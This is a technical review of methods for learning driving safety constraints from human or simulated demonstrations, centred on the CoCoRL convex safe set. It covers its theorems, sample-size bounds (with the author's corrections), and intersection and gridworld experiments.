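*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* uses about 100 human drives from one highD scenario. Its reward assumes that each driver wants to reach the far end of the road without a collision. The method learns a cumulative constraint by alternating between two steps, rather than by maximising a likelihood. It first finds the highest-reward policy whose average cost stays within a threshold, then changes the cost function to maximise the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the human drivers' average cost within the same threshold.

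The learned constraint sets a minimum distance to the car ahead, measured from centre to centre, that depends on speed. The distance is roughly 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second and about 125 to 150 metres near 40 metres per second, or three to four seconds of travel in both cases. A required distance that grows with speed is plausible, but the true constraint is unknown, and three to four seconds is well above the advised two. The gap could reflect a safety limit, a comfortable habit or the amount of traffic that day. The method also treats the 100 drivers as a single driver, and the paper leaves demonstrations from several experts to future work.

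The paper's convergence proof shows how easily a cumulative constraint can compensate for a wrong reward. Its key step uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the demonstrator is exactly at the threshold and any policy that earns more than she does breaks the constraint. For the driver who always chooses 100, with assumed rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this cost amounts to a cap of 100 on average speed. According to the paper, the method should similarly learn constraints that make suboptimal demonstrators' behaviour optimal. A driver who likes to go slowly looks suboptimal if she is assumed to want to go fast.

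A second experiment used about 1,000 human lane changes made with no other vehicles nearby, taken from exiD, another German highway dataset. The learned constraint requires a car ten metres from its target lane to move towards it, but allows a car close to the lane to move either way. The paper interprets the excluded movements as relatively unsafe. However, since there were no nearby vehicles to hit, moving away from the target lane mainly means failing to change lanes, so the constraint seems to describe the drivers' goal more than a safety limit.

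### Familiar driving and comfortable driving

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, still assume that the learner can observe the task's rewards. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, addresses a problem in the version of the likelihood that later researchers built for continuous states, which gives each step a probability φ of being safe and multiplies these probabilities along the trajectory. A single doubtful step can make a whole drive look unsafe, and so can many slightly doubtful ones, since a hundred steps with φ = 0.99 each yield a product of only 0.37. A large enough reward can also outweigh a low product and make a risky drive look attractive.

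SafeQIL evaluates each step separately by estimating how likely the demonstrators were to have visited that state. The car receives the task reward in familiar states and mostly a safety penalty in unfamiliar ones. Training also discourages the car from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above a demonstrated action in the closest familiar one. A car that has strayed can therefore still gain by returning to familiar states. Papadopoulos and Vouros do not try to recover the constraints, and knowing the reward does not help SafeQIL distinguish drivers' preferences from safety constraints. If every recorded trip is at 100, then 120 is unfamiliar, whether the driver was obeying a limit or preferred the lower speed.

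In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) explicitly include comfort preferences, caution under uncertainty and social norms among the constraints. They train their model on human traffic from inD, a set of drone recordings of intersections, and test it on other inD recordings, on highD and on rounD, a roundabout dataset. The model assigns each state transition a probability proportional to exp(−φ), where φ is a learned cost, and the planner must keep φ below 0.05. Learning φ requires no assumption about the driver's reward, but it cannot separate what she wanted from what constrained her. The planner's own goals, such as a short travel time, are added afterwards.

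Geng and colleagues set the physical limits by hand, with a speed of 13.9 metres per second, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and a distance of 10 metres to the car ahead. Their design includes comfort both in the learned constraint and as an optional goal of minimising jerk. A passenger who cares little about comfort could drop the goal, but the learned constraint would still limit her car to what the recorded drivers found normal.

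The paper's main result is that DRIVE never violates the learned soft constraint, but this measure hardly distinguishes the four methods compared on inD, where all scored 0.00 per cent on the first recording and none exceeded 0.08 per cent on the second. On highD, DRIVE scored 0.00 per cent on the soft constraint but had a violation rate of 4.58 per cent on the collision constraint, which sets the minimum distance to the car ahead. The published training formula also treats the normalising term as a constant, although that term depends on φ just as Z depends on C. Taken literally, the formula is optimised when φ is zero everywhere, which permits everything. The released code may handle this differently.

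If a nervous driver leaves three seconds to the car ahead where two would be safe, the four methods would treat shorter gaps differently. Scobee and Sastry's method would forbid them if the assumed reward favoured following more closely. The cumulative method would allow them occasionally, within a budget based on her average. SafeQIL would penalise them as unfamiliar regardless of her preferences, and DRIVE would by design treat her caution as a constraint. The highD benchmark cannot reveal when a method mistakes a preference for a safety constraint, because its agents are trained only on the reward that the learner already knows. Adding recordings of a driver who keeps a safe two-second gap would tend to relax the limit in all four methods, but so would adding recordings of a tailgater.

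## Learning constraints without knowing any driver's reward: the convex safe set

Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, starts by forbidding everything. It then permits what safe drivers have done and averages of those behaviors, without using what the drivers wanted. The likelihood methods for highway traffic instead start by permitting everything, then add a ban wherever drivers pass up something the researchers think they want. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call CoCoRL's result a worst-case or pessimistic constraint, as opposed to the minimal constraint, which forbids only what is needed to explain the demonstrations.

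### Why averaging preserves safety

In the three-driver example, Ben spends 0.2 of his time at a short gap and drives at a mean speed of 0.5, while Cem's figures are 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose a car tosses a coin at the start of each trip and follows either Ben's or Cem's policy for the whole trip. Its averages are then 0.15 and 0.65. The average of two numbers that are both within a limit is also within that limit, so the car meets the hidden limits of 0.2 and 0.8, and we can conclude this without knowing what they are.

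The general proof takes one line. Let π₁*, …, πₖ* be the demonstrated policies, let λ₁, …, λₖ be weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and let π be any policy with f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ*). Then for every cost j

Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ φⱼ · f(πᵢ*) = Σᵢ λᵢ Jⱼ(πᵢ*) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The equalities hold because costs are weighted sums of features, and the inequality holds because every demonstrator is safe. This result is Lindner and colleagues' Theorem 1. The unknown weights φⱼ and thresholds ξⱼ appear in the proof, but the learner does not need their values.

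The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature expectations. With two features, it is like the area inside a rubber band stretched around a pin for each driver. The inferred safe set contains every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull.

The proof averages the totals of whole drives, not steering movements. If one driver passes a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, a car that averages their steering angles hits the lorry, while a car that copies one of the two drivers for the whole trip gets past. The policy π need not be a mixture of the demonstrated policies. A car that goes straight on where every demonstrator turned is in the inferred safe set if its totals lie in the hull.

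### Turning the hull into constraints

For Ana at (0, 0.4), Ben at (0.2, 0.5) and Cem at (0.1, 0.8), the hull is a triangle, and each side gives one inequality. Each inequality can also serve as a cumulative constraint, which assigns a cost to each moment of the drive and limits the average. In the table, "gap" is 1 when the car is too close to the one ahead and 0 otherwise.

| Side | Inequality | Cost at each moment | Limit on the average |
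|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | y ≥ 0.4 + 0.5x | 0.5 × gap − speed | −0.4 |
| Ana to Cem | y ≤ 0.4 + 4x | speed − 4 × gap | 0.4 |
| Ben to Cem | y ≤ 1.1 − 3x | speed + 3 × gap | 1.1 |

(For discounted totals with γ = 0.99, multiply the limits by 100.) The whole algorithm then has four steps:

1. Estimate the feature expectations of each demonstrated policy from recorded drives.
2. Build the hull. Start from one demonstration chosen at random and keep adding the one that lies furthest outside, until all the rest are within a small tolerance.
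3. Write each flat side of the hull as an inequality aᵢ · f(π) ≤ bᵢ.
4. Treat aᵢ · f(s, a) as a cost with the threshold bᵢ, and let a standard solver for constrained problems find the best policy for the evaluation reward.

By Theorem 2, the last two steps find the best policy in the inferred safe set for any evaluation reward, because the hull of finitely many points is exactly the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. If the best truly safe policy lies in the hull, CoCoRL finds it or one equally good.

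Building the hull requires no model of how traffic behaves, but step 4 requires one, or at least a simulator in which the car can practise. The number of constraints, one for each side of the hull, can also become too large to handle easily. Thirty demonstrations measured on four features produce a hull with at most 405 sides, but on ten features they can produce 63,756. The tolerance in step 2 reduces this number and avoids numerical problems at the edges. It can only make the inferred set smaller, so it reduces performance somewhat but doesn't make the car less safe.

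Theorem 1 does not require the new road to resemble the old one. If the costs and thresholds stay the same, a hull built from quiet traffic remains safe in dense traffic, although the car must recompute its feature expectations, and there may be no policy on the new road that fits inside the hull. A loaded van may need a stricter threshold than the cars that supplied the demonstrations, in which case the old hull is too large. Learned rewards carry over to new roads and new limits only under further conditions, such as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proposed restriction on the class of rewards.

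### A habit in the form of a limit

The inequality y ≤ 0.4 + 4x lets a car exceed a speed of 0.4 only if it spends some of its time close to the car ahead. At a speed of 0.8, it must spend at least a tenth of the trip there. Written as a cost, y − 4x must be at most 0.4, so tailgating lowers the cost and makes the constraint easier to satisfy. No engineer would propose this safety rule. It arises because Ana likes to drive slowly, Cem drives fast and sometimes follows closely, and nobody in the sample drives fast while keeping clear.

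Suppose a passenger enjoys speed and dislikes tailgating, and the evaluation reward gives a policy the return y − 2x. Ana's policy gets 0.4, Ben's 0.1 and Cem's 0.6. A linear function on a triangle is always largest at a corner, so 0.6 is the highest return in the hull. A car at (0, 0.8) obeys both real limits and would get 0.8, assuming that traffic allows such a drive, but CoCoRL rules it out. The missing demonstration therefore lowers the return by 0.2, a quarter of what was achievable, for a passenger who wanted to drive more carefully than Cem. A passenger who cares only about speed loses nothing, because Cem is already at the speed limit.

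Adding a fourth driver, Dora, at (0, 0.8) eliminates the loss and removes the constraint y ≤ 0.4 + 4x, which she violates. Two new sides of the hull replace it: x ≥ 0, which holds for any share of time, and y ≤ 0.8, which is the real speed limit. A fifth driver at (0.2, 0.8) would similarly replace y ≤ 1.1 − 3x with x ≤ 0.2. Five well-chosen drivers are therefore enough to recover both real limits exactly, while a thousand more like Cem would not have changed the hull. The hull would still include a minimum speed that reflects only the drivers' habits.

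A new driver who is safe can break a habit but never a real limit, so a developer can find out which sides of the hull are habits only by collecting more demonstrations. Corollary 1 shows that the inferred safe set is as large as the existing demonstrations allow, because for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints under which every demonstrator is safe and that policy is not. Since the hull is convex, some line separates it from the policy's point, and that line could be the real constraint. The demonstrators would all be on the permitted side, and if their reward were zero everywhere, their driving would even be optimal. For example, a learner that permitted (0, 0.8) after seeing only Ana, Ben and Cem would be wrong if the real constraint were y ≤ 0.4 + 4x.

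People know that this is not the law, and an algorithm can use that knowledge. Suppose the developer assumes that spending less time at a short gap never makes a policy less safe, other things being equal. In the notation above, this means every cost has a zero or positive weight on x. Then any policy with the same speed as some point in the hull and a smaller x is also safe, since its cost can be no higher. The point (0, 0.8) has Cem's speed and less tailgating, so it becomes permissible without Dora. Corollary 1 still holds, because it concerns a learner that makes no such assumptions. Assuming the same about lower speed would be riskier, since a car that drives very slowly on a motorway endangers others.

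### The features decide what can become a constraint

If the developer had measured only speed, the hull would be the interval from 0.4 to 0.8, and a car that drives at 0.8 with its bumper against the next car the whole way would fall inside it. Theorem 1 would still be true, but its condition would not hold, because the cost of short gaps is not a weighted sum of features that omit gaps. The developer could not detect this from the recordings.

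Measuring too many features causes the opposite problem by excluding safe policies. If radio volume were a third feature, the car could not play its radio louder than the loudest demonstrator did. If the destination were a feature, the car at the intersection could not go straight, as its task requires. Every driver in the recordings turns left or right, so the feature "goes straight" is zero for all of them and for any average of them, and no policy that goes straight lies in the hull. Lindner and colleagues avoid this in their driving simulation by inferring the constraints over only four safety features, although the drivers' rewards also depend on other features, including the destination.

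This choice is reasonable, but it means that CoCoRL separates safety from goals at the intersection partly because a person has already decided which measurements can matter to safety. The demonstrations then determine which amounts and combinations are permitted. Within the chosen features, CoCoRL does not distinguish style from safety, as Ana's taste for low speeds shows. It treats the limits of the demonstrated behavior as the limits of safe behavior. This cannot make the car less safe as long as the demonstrators were safe, but it may forbid some of the passengers' harmless preferences.

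If every state and action is its own feature, which is the finest possible choice, the hull contains little more than mixtures of what the demonstrators did. The criticism that CoCoRL only replays its experts is strongest in this case. Lindner and colleagues name access to suitable features as one of their two main assumptions, and they expect that learning features that capture safety will matter more as tasks become more complex.

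The same arithmetic that ruled out going straight is also useful. If no demonstrator ever hits a pedestrian, the feature "hits a pedestrian" is zero at every corner of the hull and therefore everywhere in it. Because an event can't happen a negative number of times, an average of zero means it never happens. So although CoCoRL works with averages, it produces a hard constraint against any event that never happens for any demonstrator.

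### How many drivers are enough

Even one safe driver is enough to infer a safe set, since the hull is then a single point. More drivers reduce the regret, which Lindner and colleagues define as the gap between the best return in the true safe set and the best return in the inferred one. With the three drivers and the reward y − 2x, the regret is 0.2.

Theorem 3 bounds the number of demonstrations needed to bring the regret to zero. It makes three assumptions: that each driver's policy is exactly optimal for her reward under the constraints, that the drivers' rewards are independent draws from some distribution, and that the evaluation reward comes from the same distribution. The true safe set is a shape with flat sides, and a linear reward is always largest at a corner of such a shape, so each optimal driver reveals a corner. The new passenger loses something only if her reward points to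 a corner that no earlier driver has visited. Let F be an upper bound on the number of corners. Then the probability of a loss is at most δ once the number of drivers k satisfies

k ≥ log(δ/F) / log(1 − δ/F).

For F = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives 15,198 demonstrations. The bound is much looser than necessary. If a corner is best for a share p of rewards, the chance that the new passenger wants it and none of k drivers has shown it is p(1 − p)ᵏ. This chance is small both when p is small, because hardly anyone wants the corner, and when p is large, because someone has probably shown it. It is always less than 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718. The total over 100 corners is therefore less than 100/(ek), which falls below 0.05 at k = 736. For the rectangle in the example, which has four corners, the published formula requires 349 drivers and the tighter one requires 30.

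Both figures depend on the number of corners in the safe set, which can grow quickly with the number of features. Thirty limits on ten features can produce 63,756 corners, which raises even the tighter figure to about 470,000 drivers. The actual number may be far smaller, because corners that are not optimal under any driver's reward do not count.

The assumption about the evaluation reward also excludes the case that motivated the method. If all the demonstrators wanted to turn and the car has to go straight, the car's reward does not come from their distribution. Theorem 1 still guarantees safety, but Theorem 3 does not imply that the car will cross the junction efficiently.

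Real drivers are not exactly optimal. Theorem 4 therefore assumes that a driver picks safe policies with a probability that rises with their return, in proportion to exp(βG), so that a larger β means a more consistent driver. The stated requirement is

k ≥ log(δ/F) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1−γ))),

which grows roughly as exp(βd/(1−γ)). For two features, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the same 100 corners, it comes to about 3.7 billion demonstrations. With γ = 0.99, the number has 88 digits. It also increases with β, although drivers who choose better should reveal the corners sooner.

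The proof of this theorem also has a gap. It uses exp(−βd/(1−γ)) as a lower bound on the probability that a demonstration falls exactly on a given corner. But the drivers choose from a continuous range of policies, so the model defines a probability density, which assigns no positive probability to any single point. For example, when β is small enough that βd/(1−γ) is 0.01, drivers choose among safe policies almost at random. The formula then implies that two demonstrations are enough for 100 corners. But these drivers would practically never land on a corner, and whenever the passenger's best policy is a single corner, some regret would remain after any number of demonstrations.

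The weaker half of the theorem, that expected regret tends to zero, still holds because every neighbourhood of a corner has positive probability, so the hull approaches the corners as demonstrations are added. If drivers' shares of time at a short gap were spread evenly between 0 and the limit of 0.2, the highest share among k drivers would fall short of the limit by 0.2/(k + 1) on average, which is 0.02 for nine drivers and never exactly zero. The original statement would also hold if the list of policies were finite, but with N policies the smallest probability would have to include a factor of 1/N, and the required number of demonstrations would rise about N-fold.

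### Recorded drives instead of known averages

All of this assumes that the drivers' feature expectations are known. A developer can only estimate them by averaging over the drives she recorded. If Ben's true share is 0.2 but his recorded share is 0.23, the estimated hull includes policies that break the limit.

Theorem 5 states how many drives per driver keep such violations below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For n constraints and k drivers, the published condition is

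n_traj > d log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)).

It rests on McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value when no single observation can move it much. The inequality uses the squares of those possible movements, and the proof leaves out the squares. If features and cost weights lie between 0 and 1, the cost of one drive can be as high as d/(1−γ), so replacing one drive can move the average of n_traj drives by up to d/(n_traj(1−γ)). Squaring this and adding it up over the drives gives the corrected condition

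n_traj > d² log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²).

If the costs themselves lie between 0 and 1 at every moment, the factor d² drops out.

For the three drivers and their two limits, with γ = 0.99, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of 5 on the discounted total (a share of 0.05), the published condition requires 20 drives from each driver. The corrected one requires 3,830, or 958 without the factor d², which can be dropped here because both costs lie between 0 and 1. These are worst-case figures for drivers whose trips vary as much as possible. If Ben's share varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.1, 16 drives reduce the standard error of his average to 0.025. The theorem's main conclusion, that the error vanishes as recordings accumulate, survives the correction, but the published count is not a sound basis for deciding how many drives to record.

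A developer who does not want to tolerate any excess can use an alternative that Lindner and colleagues describe, the guaranteed hull. She puts a confidence region around each driver's estimated point. The guaranteed hull consists of the points that are in the convex hull of the true points no matter where in their regions the true points lie. If the regions contain the true points, every policy in the guaranteed hull is safe.

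For the triangle, suppose each coordinate is uncertain by the same margin in both directions. With a margin of 0.02, the guaranteed hull covers 43 per cent of the triangle's area. With a margin of 0.05 it covers 2 per cent, and above about 0.058 it is empty. In the worst case, 95 per cent confidence in a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,100 drives from each driver, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 6,900. Lindner and colleagues warn that the guaranteed hull can be too conservative in practice and takes more computation.

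The convex safe set also fails for events that no demonstrator causes, such as collisions. If every driver has zero collisions, the hull has no width in the collision dimension. If each driver's collision rate could be anything from zero to some small number, no point lies in the hull for every possible combination of rates, so the guaranteed hull is empty however many drives one records. Here too it would help to assume a direction, namely that fewer collisions are never less safe.

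### Provably unsafe policies and the region in between

Lindner and colleagues also identify policies outside the hull that must be unsafe, assuming the drivers are optimal. If a driver's policy is optimal for a reward that is linear in the features, it cannot lie in the interior of the true safe set, because a nearby safe policy would then earn more reward. A policy must therefore be unsafe if enlarging the hull to include it would put a driver's policy in the interior.

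A policy at (0.1, 0.9) lies straight above Cem. If it were safe, the triangle formed by it, Ana and Ben would also be safe, and Cem would lie strictly inside that triangle. Cem could then not be optimal, so (0.1, 0.9) must be unsafe. This agrees with the real speed limit of 0.8. The policies ruled out this way form one wedge above Cem and another to the right of Ben.

The uncertain region is everything outside the hull and the wedges. It contains safe points, such as Dora's (0, 0.8), and unsafe ones, such as (0.25, 0.75), which breaks the limit on short gaps.

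The label "safe" is more reliable than the label "unsafe". Suppose that Cem drove at 0.7 because he finds that speed pleasant, not because a constraint held him back. His preference for a middle speed is then not linear in the two features, and he is not at the edge of the true safe set. The wedge above him would still contain the safe policy (0.1, 0.75), which the learner would wrongly label unsafe. It would mistake a preference for a constraint, just as it did under a wrongly assumed reward. The hull does not depend on why Cem chose his speed. The uncertain region is therefore a more reliable guide than the wedges to what a learner has yet to find out.

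Lindner and colleagues' division of the space suggests where to ask for further demonstrations. In the example, a developer might ask someone to drive fast while keeping a long gap, which would produce a demonstration like Dora's. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also seeks useful new demonstrations, but with a different method. It fits the demonstrations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes a range of plausible functions instead of a single best guess. It then draws several plausible versions of the unknown constraint from this model and uses them to generate informative demonstrations. These need not include any violations, which matters on a road because nobody should have to drive dangerously to teach a car what is unsafe.

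Without new demonstrations, a learner has to decide how to treat what it has not seen. Papadopoulos and Vouros penalise unfamiliar states but let the car pass through them if the reward outweighs the penalty. CoCoRL excludes every policy outside the hull, however large the reward. But it checks only a policy's expected totals, so the car may enter a situation that no demonstrator met as long as those totals stay inside the hull.

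### Safe on average

Ben spends a fifth of his time at a short gap, perhaps a few minutes on every trip. A car that keeps a proper distance on four trips out of five and tailgates for the whole of the fifth, always at Ben's mean speed, has the same feature expectations, (0.2, 0.5). CoCoRL and the constraint itself therefore treat the two the same, although the four safe trips do little for someone who is in the car, or in front of it, on the fifth.

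Better features can help. A developer could include in the state a running count of the time spent at a short gap, and define a feature that switches to 1 once the count passes half of the planned trip. If no demonstrator has such a drive, the feature is zero throughout the hull, and the constraints forbid the tailgating trip outright. If one in a hundred of Ben's drives is like this, up to one in a hundred of the car's may be too. However, the developer has to anticipate the danger, and each added feature gives the hull another dimension that the demonstrations must cover.

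Recordings are also a poor guide to rare events. A driver with no collisions in 1,000 recorded drives could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence, which would be terrible. Setting her rate to zero makes the constraint cautious, because it allows the car no collisions. But the car's own collision rate is just as uncertain if the planner estimates it from 1,000 simulated drives. If none of them ends in a collision, the planner may accept a policy that would collide in one drive out of 500.

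One tailgater among the demonstrators is enough to extend the hull to include unsafe driving. If a fourth driver had been at (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 0.8), averages between her and Cem would let the car spend up to 60 per cent of its time too close to the car ahead. More recordings of her driving would only locate her corner of the hull more precisely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that learning from such drivers will require better models of how people demonstrate, or labels that mark which drives are safe.

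## Testing the convex safe set at a simulated intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at the four-way intersection from their opening example, using highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator. The demonstrators were computer-generated drivers, not recorded people, and they obeyed limits the researchers had set. The test therefore shows how the method performs when its main assumptions hold.

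### The drivers and the four safety features

The car approaches the intersection and can accelerate, slow down or turn. Each driver's reward combines a goal (left, right or straight on) with a style, meaning her preferences about speed and heading angle. Rewards and costs are both weighted sums of features, which include the car's position, speed and heading, and indicators for the three goals and for unsafe events. The researchers produced each demonstration by optimising a driver for her own reward under the shared constraints.

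The hull used four features, which were driving too fast, being too close to another vehicle, colliding and leaving the road. It left out the goal indicators, since including them would have ruled out going straight.

In this design, a driver's liking for speed is part of her reward, and the time she spends above the speed limit is one of the features used to build the hull. If the limit is 50 km/h, a driver who likes 30 and one who likes 45 both score zero on "too fast", so their preferred speeds don't affect the inferred constraints. This separates style from safety better than the example of Ana, Ben and Cem, where mean speed was a feature and the learner inferred a minimum speed from Ana's slow driving. But the researchers had already told the learner at what speed "too fast" begins, so it only had to infer how much speeding the constraints allow, alone and in combination with the other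 three events.

The hull can be sensitive to such choices. Suppose a developer included heading as a signed angle, with left turns negative and right turns positive. An equal mixture of left-turning and right-turning drivers would then average zero, the same as a car going straight. If she instead recorded only the size of the turn, going straight would lie outside the hull.

### Searching for a policy inside the hull

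Once the hull is known, the car still needs a policy that stays inside it and earns a high return. For this Lindner and colleagues used the constrained cross-entropy method, which Wen and Topcu published in 2018. It adjusts the parameters of a driving controller by repeated sampling:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the controller's parameters.
2. Draw a batch of candidate controllers, drive each one in the simulator, and estimate its return and its feature expectations.
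3. Rank the candidates by how badly they violate the inferred constraints, with the smallest violation first. Rank candidates that violate nothing by their return.
4. Keep the best few, fit a new distribution to them, and go back to step 2.

(The published pseudocode sorts in descending order, which would put the worst violators first. This must be a slip.)

Suppose the method keeps two controllers from a batch of five. Three respect the constraints, with returns of 6, 4 and 1, and two violate them, with returns of 9 and 8. The method keeps the controllers with returns of 6 and 4, and the next batch resembles them. If all five had violated the constraints, it would have kept the two with the smallest violations, whatever their returns. The search therefore looks for the hull first, then for a good policy within it.

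Lindner and colleagues report that the search occasionally found no permitted policy when the hull was small, probably because it relies on random exploration to find the first one. Noise in the simulator's estimates of feature expectations may add to the problem, since it can make a policy that belongs in a very small hull appear to lie outside it.

When traffic is unchanged, the hull contains policies even if a search finds none, because its corners are the demonstrated policies. A car that could reproduce one of them would have a permitted policy. A planner could start from such a policy if it had the demonstrator's controller, which is available when the drivers are simulated. With human drivers, it would have only recordings.

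### A fallback that never crosses

When the search failed, the car switched to a default controller that stops before the intersection and stays there, which earns a return of zero. Lindner and colleagues count this as safe and chart how often the car used the default controller alongside the constraint violations. The two figures are best read together because a car that never enters the intersection has little opportunity to violate a constraint. The average return doesn't show how often the car stopped, since an average of 0.6 could come from a car that always crosses and earns 0.6, or from one that earns 0.9 on two trips out of three and doesn't cross on the third.

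The stationary car may not lie in the hull. If it scores zero on all four features, while every demonstrator drives too fast or too close at least briefly, no average of the demonstrators matches it. The researchers rely on their own knowledge to judge it safe, and they could have used that knowledge earlier by adding the stationary car to the demonstrations. The hull would then contain at least one policy that the car can easily carry out, along with every average between standing still and the other drivers, and all of these would be safe by Theorem 1. This might work less well in heavy traffic, where other cars can come too close to a stationary one.

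### The same tasks, a new goal and new traffic

The first of the three tests used the same traffic and the same distribution of tasks for learning and evaluation. In the second, the constraints were learned only from drivers who turned left or right, and the evaluation reward favoured going straight. In the third, the demonstrators drove among very defensive drivers, and the car then had to cross among very aggressive ones.

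In all three tests, CoCoRL returned policies that were safe on average, though not necessarily on every crossing. Every policy the search found inside the hull satisfied the true constraints. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL's policies also earned high returns.

This result adds only modestly to the proof. The demonstrators were safe and the hull used the right features, so Theorem 1 already implied that any policy actually inside the hull would be safe. The estimation could still have gone wrong, since both the corners of the hull and the position of the car's own policy were estimated from a limited number of simulated drives, but the errors were evidently small enough in these tests. The experiment used five random seeds, and five independent runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. Each seed covered several evaluation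 rewards and numbers of demonstrations, so more than five policies were tested, but they were not independent. The main reason to expect safety in another run is therefore the theorem.

The returns are more informative, because no theorem guaranteed them in the second and third tests. The car that had to go straight after seeing only turns still performed well. Going straight evidently did not require a combination of speeding and closeness that the turning drivers had never shown.

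Among aggressive drivers the hull stays safe, since the limits are the same, but it may no longer contain any way of crossing the intersection. Suppose the real constraint lets a car spend 20 per cent of a drive too close to others. The demonstrators drove among defensive drivers, who leave generous gaps, and none spent more than 8 per cent. Among aggressive drivers, who cut in, every way of crossing requires at least 12 per cent. The car could cross within the real limit, but the hull ends at 8 per cent, so the car stops and waits. If every way of crossing required 25 per cent, waiting would be correct. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases, because the demonstrations never came near the limit. Demonstrations recorded in aggressive traffic would probably have included more time too close to others and produced a larger hull, but Lindner and colleagues describe only the transfer from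 defensive traffic to aggressive.

### What the rival methods learned

The intersection experiment compared CoCoRL with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that received each demonstrator's reward and learned a single penalty to add to it. This method therefore had more information than CoCoRL. Its policies earned decent returns but were often unsafe. They usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but broke limits that conflict with the reward, such as those on speed and distance to other vehicles. A study that counted only crashes might have found little difference between the two methods. Violations became substantially more frequent when the penalty was applied to a new reward, as would be expected because its size is fixed.

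The paper also describes two baselines that are not given the rewards. Average IRL infers a reward for every driver and adds their average to the evaluation reward. Shared Reward IRL splits each driver's inferred reward into a part specific to her, with weights θᵢ, and a part common to all drivers, with weights φ. The common part is supposed to capture the constraints.

Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his doctoral thesis, writes all three baselines as one procedure. It takes the drivers in turn, finds a policy π̂ for the current estimate of driver i's reward, and compares her feature expectations with that policy's:

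∇ = f(πᵢ*) − f(π̂), then θᵢ ← θᵢ + α_θ ∇ and φ ← φ + α_φ ∇.

If the driver spends less time close to other cars than the policy does, the weight on closeness falls. Setting the learning rate α_φ to 0 gives the Average IRL baseline, and setting the learning rate α_θ to 0 with each θᵢ fixed at its true value gives the Known Reward IRL baseline.

For Shared Reward IRL both rates are positive and all weights start at zero. Every correction to one of the θᵢ therefore also goes into φ, scaled by the ratio of the two rates, and at every point in training

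φ = (α_φ / α_θ) Σᵢ θᵢ.

The baseline's "shared constraint" is a multiple of the sum of the drivers' individual rewards, so it includes anything most of them want, whether that is keeping clear of other cars or getting somewhere fast. The baseline's failure is therefore weak evidence against more careful ways of splitting a reward into individual and common parts.

A car that picks a demonstrator at random for each trip and copies her without error is also safe, because the resulting mixture lies inside the hull. CoCoRL with an exact planner can never earn less reward than this imitator, since it could choose the same policy. When the task changes to going straight, the imitator keeps turning left or right, so CoCoRL's advantage at the intersection is that it can pursue a new goal within the old limits.

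### Smaller worlds with exact solutions

Lindner and colleagues also ran tests in which linear programming finds the best policy exactly, so a weak search cannot affect the results. In a 3 × 3 grid, an agent moves one cell at a time or stays put, earns rewards in goal cells, and must limit its visits to certain other cells. The researchers drew the positions, rewards, costs and thresholds at random and used 100 random seeds. They tested the learned constraints with the original goals and then with new ones. In the final test, they learned the constraints in a grid where the agent always moved as intended, then tested them in one where it made a random move 20 per cent of the time.

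CoCoRL was safe throughout, and its return approached the best safe return as demonstrations increased. All three IRL baselines violated constraints. For the grid with random moves, Lindner plots returns on a scale that extends to 1.8. The best safe policy has a return of 1, so any higher return requires violating a constraint. In a comparison with unchanged goals, based on the 95th percentile of the constraint values, Known Reward IRL earned high returns but stayed unsafe. The other two baselines were unsafe at first, then became safe but earned less as demonstrations increased.

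An even simpler test in Lindner's thesis involves no movement. The agent picks a point in a space of two, four or six dimensions, subject to 8, 12 or 16 random linear constraints. More dimensions required more demonstrations, but more constraints made no noticeable difference. This suggests that the bound in Theorem 3 is a poor guide to how many drivers one needs. In six dimensions, going from 8 constraints to 16 raises the maximum number of corners from 16 to 352, so even the tighter version of the bound, which is proportional to that number, rises 22-fold. Part of the mismatch arises because the theorem concerns when the loss is likely to be exactly zero, whereas the experiment reports the average return, which can be high while many corners are still missing.

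### From 200 controllers to 200 people

Each of the 200 demonstrations at the intersection is a policy, and a developer has to estimate its feature expectations. If 16 drives per person were enough, she would need 3,200 recorded crossings, with the driver identified each time. Traffic recordings rarely include repeated drives by the same identified person, since a drone above a road typically films each car for one short passage. With only one drive per policy, Lindner notes, guaranteeing safety may require a further assumption, for instance that every recorded drive is safe in itself. She could then build the hull directly from the feature totals of each drive, but this gives up much of the flexibility of cumulative constraints.

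Errors also matter more as the number of drivers grows. Suppose 200 people all drive exactly at a limit of 0.2, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 0.025. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 200 estimates will be about 0.27 on average, and the hull will extend that far. CoCoRL is likely to include such an estimate because it keeps adding whichever demonstration lies furthest outside the hull.

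If 1 per cent of drivers break the limits, a random sample of 200 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and under the same rule she will be among the first that the algorithm adds if her driving is extreme. In the simulation, more demonstrations raised the return without reducing safety. With real drivers, collecting enough demonstrations for a high return would also make it likely that the sample includes someone dangerous. A developer could discard the most extreme drivers, but the hull needs extreme drivers who are safe, and the developer could not tell the safe ones from the unsafe ones using the recordings. Lindner and colleagues did not test unsafe demonstrators or features that a system had learned for itself.

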